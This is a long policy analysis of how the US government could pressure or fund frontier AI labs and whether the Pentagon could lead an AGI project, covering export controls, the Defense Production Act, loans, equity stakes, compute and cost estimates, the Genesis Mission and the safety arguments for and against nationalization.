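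In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Under a similar rule, a lab might need licenses for some of its own researchers, because US law treats sharing controlled technology with many foreign nationals as an export even inside the United States. The controls generally do not cover information that a company has published, so open-weight models would be harder to restrict.

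The government can also charge companies for permission to export. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. A similar deal would give the government much more leverage over an AI lab that depended on customers or data centers abroad than over one that could sell all its computing power at home.

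Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used this authority to propose requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trains a powerful model. The law exempts the exchange of informational materials, which might include some AI output.

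Several labs have foreign investors, so a president could try to use the emergency law on a lab's domestic business too. Courts would probably resist this, because a foreign minority stake is a weak reason to control an American company's sales to American customers, and the tariff ruling has already narrowed what presidents can do under the law.

### Secrecy, clearances, land and power

The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so it generally cannot classify a lab's privately funded research. The main exceptions are narrow. A 1951 law lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Information about nuclear weapons design is restricted regardless of who produces it, which could matter if a model learned to generate it.

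A lab that wants classified work accepts much more government control. It needs cleared staff and approved facilities, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a security clearance. Courts rarely question a decision to deny one. But revoking a lab's clearance would not affect its commercial business, and the Pentagon would lose the lab's help on classified projects.

The government can bargain with AI developers that want to build on federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers and power plants. It could write conditions into the leases, such as reserving some computing for federal use. But most data centers are on private land, where local governments control zoning and states handle many of the environmental permits. Federal regulators have more influence over large power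 lines and connections to the interstate grid.

Delaying a power connection could hurt a developer badly while electricity is scarce. But it would be a clumsy way to win a dispute over military AI, because many data center sites serve several companies and their other customers. A delay aimed at one lab could easily hold up a cloud company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Loans and ownership stakes

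The largest source of public money outside the AI budget is the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend up to $200 billion to companies important to national security. That equals about 27 percent of the four hyperscalers' expected 2026 capital spending. The $200 billion is a ceiling, and Congress sets aside only enough to cover expected losses on the loans. Borrowers also have to repay the money, so the loans are worth far less to them than contracts for the same amount.

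Amazon and Microsoft can borrow cheaply without the Pentagon's help, but a smaller data center company might accept a condition, such as reserving capacity for the military, in exchange for a loan it could not get elsewhere. OpenAI could be tempted too, because it has committed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing. Its chief financial officer suggested in November 2025 that a federal guarantee could make its borrowing cheaper, but quickly withdrew the remark after criticism.

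The government has also begun to buy shares. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company in grants and other funding. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, by investing $400 million.

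Similar stakes in the leading labs would cost far more. At investors' November valuation of Anthropic, a 10 percent stake would cost $150 billion, more than three times the Pentagon's whole request for AI computing. The Intel deal was possible partly because the company was struggling and already depended on federal grants. The administration has proposed a National Security Investment Fund that could make more investments, but even a large fund would probably buy more influence over suppliers of chips, minerals and power than over a frontier lab.

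Congress is considering limits on the Pentagon's ownership stakes in private companies. In June, a Senate defense panel proposed rules for these stakes, along with an oversight board and briefings to lawmakers, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would restrict using the act to buy shares.

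### What restrains the government

Courts can stop an unlawful order quickly. Bullock expected a lab facing a DPA order to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to ask a judge to suspend the order within days. In the Anthropic case, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other designation during a war. Even a company that wins can therefore lose months of defense business before a final ruling.

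Other companies have an interest in resisting a precedent that officials could use against them. Technology trade groups supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Such groups let their members oppose the Pentagon without acting alone, which is useful to cloud companies that have accepted its terms. The docket also lists supporting briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The range of supporters shows how widely the case alarmed people, but their briefs did not persuade the majority.

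The administration also wants the AI industry to grow. The four hyperscalers' capital spending equals about 2.2 percent of US gross domestic product, and their share prices affect millions of Americans' savings. An order that stopped a major developer from renting computing power could also hurt its suppliers and lenders. Officials worried that Huang's absence from Nvidia could slow the United States in its technology race with China, so they have reason not to damage such a company themselves.

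The Pentagon's need for the product weakens its threats too, as its six-month phase-out of Claude showed. Rozenshtein notes that the supply-chain-risk label contradicts a DPA order, which would have meant that Claude was essential to national defense. The government can credibly threaten to exclude a model when it has good substitutes. Without them, it has more reason to compel the supplier, but a long dispute would also harm it most.

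### Bills before Congress

None of the main AI bills of late 2026 would let the Pentagon order a lab to train a particular model:

- **The DPA Modernization Act** would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit may be modest in practice, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.
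- **A bipartisan Senate bill on military AI** would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.
- **The leaked Anthropic-backed bill** would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has said it will rewrite.
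- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would greatly expand the government's power to block, and would stop the Pentagon's suppliers from building the most advanced systems.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

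## Could the Pentagon lead a project to build AGI?

The Pentagon could lead a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if Congress gave it far more money than the Pentagon has requested for AI, and if companies supplied most of the computing and staff. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The bills now before Congress would mostly regulate private AI development. Other proposals would have the government lead or own AGI development, but Congress has funded none of them, and few would put the Pentagon in command.

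The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is now called the Super Intelligence Office. The new name marks no technical milestone, and follows a September executive order that told all agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office still supplies the military with AI tools such as Maven, as it did before the change.

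### Who would pay, own and command?

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is stricter than most definitions.

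The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts. The Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating for supplies. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024) notes that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. The commission also did not say who would own the finished system or decide how to use it.

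Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government project a few months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected it to begin by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no startup could protect or control superintelligence. The project might be a joint venture among the government, the labs and the cloud companies, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. One of the essays, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, estimates that a cluster with 10,000 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4 would cost about $1 trillion.

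Under "soft" nationalization, companies would keep ownership while the government gradually gained control through contracts, security rules, export controls and shareholdings. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains. The government has already taken some of these steps, such as imposing chip export controls and acquiring a stake in Intel, but no one has combined them into a plan to direct AGI research.

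Proposals from 2026 focus more on ownership and wealth than on a race against China. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent public stake in the major AI companies. President Trump said in June that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, according to *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a critical article from the free-market think tank CEI. At November's valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would be worth almost $1.4 trillion, more than the Senate's draft defense bill. The government would have to pay that much unless it obtained the shares another way, such as through a tax paid in stock.

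In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed a cheaper route, in which the government could take over the two labs if investors decided that they had no financial value. It would then run them as national laboratories under democratic control. No such collapse has happened, and Anthropic's record share sale in November makes one look less likely, at least for now.

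| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's program | Congress, through contracts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Aschenbrenner's joint venture | Companies and Congress | Not settled | National security officials |
| Soft nationalization | Mostly investors | The companies | The companies, within growing federal limits |
| Sanders's public stake | Depends on how the government gets the shares | The public and private shareholders, half each | Company managers, answering partly to the public |
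| Takeover of failed labs | Congress | The public | National laboratories |

Congress has so far asked the Pentagon only to study AGI. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for FY2026 created a committee of senior defense officials to assess where AI is heading and develop policies for it. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Lawfare points out that the act mentions AGI but does not define it. In June 2026, a House member proposed an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon that would study AGI's implications for national security and prepare for them.

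The White House has moved further from government leadership of AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

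### What would a Manhattan Project cost today?

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, and NASA's budget during the Apollo program reached about 0.8 percent. These shares come from Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch AI article that converted them to $122 billion and $244 billion in the economy of mid-2025. The economy has grown since. The Senate Appropriations Committee's figures for the FY2027 defense bill imply a GDP of about $33.3 trillion, which gives these amounts:

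| Spending | Share of GDP | Amount in today's economy | Share of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $133 billion | 18% |
| NASA, peak year of Apollo | 0.8% | $266 billion | 36% |
| Four hyperscalers' capex, 2026 | 2.2% | $730 billion | 100% |
| Pentagon's AI computing request, all years | 0.14% | $46 billion | 6.3% |

The four companies are therefore spending more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy and almost three times NASA's. Their AI spending alone, probably $480 billion to $650 billion, is still about twice NASA's share. The NASA figure overstates Apollo's share because it includes the agency's other programs.

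A project the size of Apollo would take a quarter of the regular defense bill every year, and one the size of the Manhattan Project would take an eighth. Congress could afford either, but the Senate's appropriators could not fit $46 billion of AI computing into this year's bill without large cuts elsewhere. A request several times larger would need a new source of money or a much greater sense of emergency.

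A project's share of GDP measures how much effort a country put in, not how much it got. In the 1940s no private company was trying to build an atomic bomb, so the government funded the whole field. Spending the same share of GDP today would make the government one of several large buyers of AI chips.

### How large could a national AI project get?

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They imagined the government starting a project that pools companies' AI computing and spends on the scale of the Apollo program. They assumed the project would have enough money and political support, and asked which physical limits would remain.

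Their first calculation starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent of it going to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expected that to improve by 30 percent a year. The project would then use all its chips for one 100-day run. It would reach 40 percent of their maximum speed, and would double that speed by using less precise numbers:

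0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Their second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. If American purchases followed their recent trend, the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run when they wrote. They thought a national project could reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

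Berg and Ho put the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average, and concluded that electricity would be less of a bottleneck than chips. That figure looks much too low. At full power, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Under their assumptions, more efficient chips would roughly halve that, but getting down to 7.4 gigawatts also requires multiplying by the 40 percent utilization rate. Chips that reach 40 percent of their maximum speed still draw far more than 40 percent of their maximum power, because moving data and waiting for it also use electricity.

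Without that step, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's more recent figures give similar estimates. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the project's three-year budget of $732 billion would buy about 19 gigawatts. Today's largest Nvidia sites have 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need more than 22 gigawatts.

The difference matters most if the project uses a single site. Berg and Ho suggested expanding planned data centers in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, by diverting about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, those shares would be about 10 percent and 29 percent. Spreading the training over several sites would make it easier to find enough power but harder to run the training.

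Private construction has since matched most of the rest of the estimate. The hyperscalers expect to spend as much in 2026 as Berg and Ho's hypothetical project would in three years, although not all of it on AI. If recent growth continued, AI chips worldwide would reach the equivalent of about 52 million H100s by the end of 2026. The United States had about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that share, American sites would have the equivalent of about 39 million H100s, well above Berg and Ho's figure and a year earlier than they estimated.

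The same study projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware alone and need 9 gigawatts of power. If that is right, even without a national program, a company could spend more on one machine than the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today.

Companies have not pooled their chips. Most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers were using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30 percent of those sold. OpenAI, the largest, had 1.7 million. Combining all five would have given one project 3.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI had alone. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, so the merger would have been worth a little less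 than one year of growth. Berg and Ho reached a similar answer from older data.

### What money cannot quickly fix

Other buyers have already ordered much of the equipment a late entrant would need, as Alphabet's huge purchase commitments suggest. An order under the Defense Production Act could give the Pentagon priority for chips, but it would leave fewer for other customers, which could include the project's own partners, the American labs.

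Electricity takes longer to supply than computers. xAI built its first Colossus data center in just over four months, but Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch AI finding that power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. They expect government backing to shorten that considerably. For example, the government could give the project priority access to gas turbines, though local residents and state regulators would still have a say in where the plants and transmission lines go.

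Pay is a problem for any lab whose researchers are civil servants. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories partly avoid the federal pay scale because contractors employ their scientists, and a new AI laboratory could do the same. Even with higher pay, some researchers who are willing to sell the military a chatbot might refuse to build AGI under its command.

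Security clearances would further limit whom the project could hire. They take months to process and are ordinarily open only to US citizens, while many leading AI researchers in the United States are citizens of other countries. Starting with the citizens it could clear quickly would leave the project with less talent, and leaving part of its research unclassified would weaken the main argument for having a secret project.

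The Pentagon's buying process is also slow compared with private construction. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has put the time to approve a new system at 18 months. If a new data center took that long to approve, the computing power of the largest one would grow about sixfold in the meantime at that rate. Officials would have to plan for the size they expected the largest data center to reach, or accept a site that would be small by comparison when it opened.

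The Super Intelligence Office would also need more managers. An anonymous source told Vincent that several of its senior posts were empty in November, and the Pentagon would not say who was running Maven. The office would struggle to take on an Apollo-sized program soon if it is still filling these jobs.

### A new lab, a consortium or requisitioned computers?

A new government laboratory would give officials the clearest control, because they would own the computers and the finished model, choose the research and decide who had access. But the laboratory would also face all the delays described above at once and start without a trained model. Its closest existing equivalent, Lawrence Livermore, belongs to the Energy Department, which has more experience running large research computers than the Pentagon does.

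A consortium would be much faster to start. The labs would keep their staff and cloud contracts, and the government would contribute money, power and security. But the members would have to share their most valuable secrets with direct competitors. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium of the 1980s, had the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic is now publicly traded, and its shareholders value it at $1.5 trillion largely because of what it knows that its competitors do not. Congress would probably need to grant an antitrust exemption, and it would have to offer each company something worth more than the lead it would give up.

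The government could also try to take over private computers. Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act to requisition power plants, but the president's power to requisition property under the act lapsed in 1953. Officials would have to rely on the act's vaguer allocation power or ask Congress for a new law. The Constitution would also require the government to compensate owners for any property it took.

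Requisitioning all the computing that the five developers had at the end of 2025 would have cost roughly $43 billion a year, almost as much as the Pentagon's whole multiyear request, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If their computing grew as fast as the world total, the annual cost would reach about $110 billion by the end of 2026. Taking all of it would also shut down ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including the versions that the Pentagon and thousands of businesses use. Taking only the part that the labs use for research would avoid this and cost perhaps half as much.

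A consortium is the most realistic of the three options, because the labs' employees know how to train frontier models, and requisitioning computers would not bring those employees along. If the Pentagon led a consortium, it would mostly provide funding and supervise security. It would depend on the members' cooperation at least as much as it now depends on their products.

### The Genesis Mission

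The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, runs the nearest thing to a national AI project, the Genesis Mission. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. Officials compare it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI to speed up science and engineering, and none of its published challenges is to build AGI.

The Energy Department is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a shared platform, and paying teams to work on problems such as fusion energy, nuclear cleanup and the electrical grid. The Pentagon is a partner in the effort, with a role in six of the 18 challenges listed in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), including quantum computing, the detection of biological threats and faster design of weapon components.

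The $5 billion in that July announcement covers commitments from more than 15 agencies, and the White House did not say how much of it was new money. The Energy Department's own awards are much smaller:

- **December 2025:** over $320 million, mostly to begin the platform, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025).
- **July 2026:** 278 projects, after a call for applications worth $294 million.
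- **October 2026:** $159 million for 12 larger projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The total is about $610 million if the October awards came out of the $294 million, or about $770 million if they were additional. At their average pace for 2026, the four hyperscalers spend that much on capital projects in seven to nine hours.

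Most of the money for the Genesis Mission's early awards came from the Energy Department's regular budget, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. The July 2025 reconciliation law added $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for nuclear security. For FY2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new department office of AI and quantum computing that would support the mission.

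Both chambers rejected that request, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate's November draft allows up to about $467.8 million for related work, 39 percent of the request, and Congress had not passed a final bill. "We are limited by funding," Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, several times what the Energy Department has awarded. The White House's top science official expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Genesis may therefore grow partly at the expense of other science.

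Congress's reluctance to fund Genesis suggests that a larger project would also struggle to win funding. Genesis has bipartisan goals, help from companies and work for laboratories across the country, but it still could not get $1.2 billion. IFP partly blames the 26 challenges the mission began with, writing that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26." AGI would be a single goal, but legislators would find it harder to tell whether the project was close to reaching it than whether a reactor had become cheaper to build.

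IFP also suggests that the Energy Department might do better as a coordinator than as a leader in computing, because companies spend so much more. The same reasoning applies to the Pentagon. The government contributes most where it has something companies lack, such as classified data, nuclear expertise or the authority to set security rules.

### Would government leadership make AGI safer?

The usual argument for a government project starts with the risk of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, but rivals have a clear incentive to steal a model's weights, since a copy would save them the cost of training it. A government project could move researchers to guarded sites, isolate their networks and investigate their backgrounds.

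The original Manhattan Project was under government control, yet one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Supporters of a Pentagon project can fairly reply that private AI labs have even less protection against foreign spies than Los Alamos had. But the government can improve the labs' security without taking over their research. In the FY2026 defense act, Congress directed the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, Lawfare reports. Officials could make such guidance a condition of federal contracts, or Congress could make it law. The danger of theft is therefore a better argument for strict security rules than for a Pentagon laboratory.

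Public control is a separate argument for a government project. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of "oligarchs". Voters can replace a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI, and Congress can cut off an agency's money. But a president with sole command of AGI would also hold a dangerous amount of power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a company could forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans. In a single national project, no outside supplier could refuse such uses.

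Only a few legislators know the details of secret programs. This weakens an argument supporters could make, that courts and Congress restrain agencies more than they restrain companies. Since changing its name, the Super Intelligence Office has removed all but two of its leaders from its public website. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there is "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied".

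Congress faced a similar choice after the Second World War and moved nuclear research from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. If the aim is public control, a civilian agency with its own inspectors would be a better choice than the Pentagon to run an AGI project, though it would still keep many secrets. Independent researchers can now test Claude and ChatGPT and publish what they find. A secret project could give some of them security clearances, but far fewer people would look for faults, and most could not publish their results.

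Combining the labs could also reduce racing among them. Each company has a reason to cut short its safety tests if it thinks a competitor is about to overtake it. A single project would have no domestic competitor and could take the time to finish them. It could also use the pooled computing power for safety research that no single lab would pay for.

A Pentagon project could replace the race between companies with a race between countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage American AI projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centers, rather than let the United States build a decisive advantage. They think mutual fear of sabotage could deter both sides from seeking sole control of the technology. An open push for superintelligence at one huge site would give China both a reason to attack and a convenient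 target.

A defender of the commission's plan might reply that China has reason to fear American AI whoever builds it, and that losing the race would be worse than provoking a rival. The first point is fair, since private labs are already building at a larger scale than Berg and Ho's national project. But if private companies will reach that scale anyway, the case for the project is also weaker, because a declared military race would provoke China further and may gain the United States only a year of growth in computing power.

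The last objection is that government would slow AI down. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always in the name of goals such as safety, security or fairness. That pattern is weak evidence against government control, because governments took control of nuclear weapons and few people want them to give it up. The Pentagon's record with technology programs is more worrying, since VHSIC did not catch up with commercial chips and the Strategic Computing Initiative fell well short of general machine intelligence.

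Five competing labs can also try five approaches, while a single project may bet on the wrong one. A well-run project could reduce that risk by paying for several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium by different processes and also pursued plutonium, because nobody knew which would work.

People who fear AGI would see a slower pace as a reason to support government leadership. The commission wanted a national project so that the country would reach AGI first, while people who want less racing favor a project that can pause. Both groups could support the same bill, but the project's commander would have to choose between their goals the first time a safety test delayed a training run.
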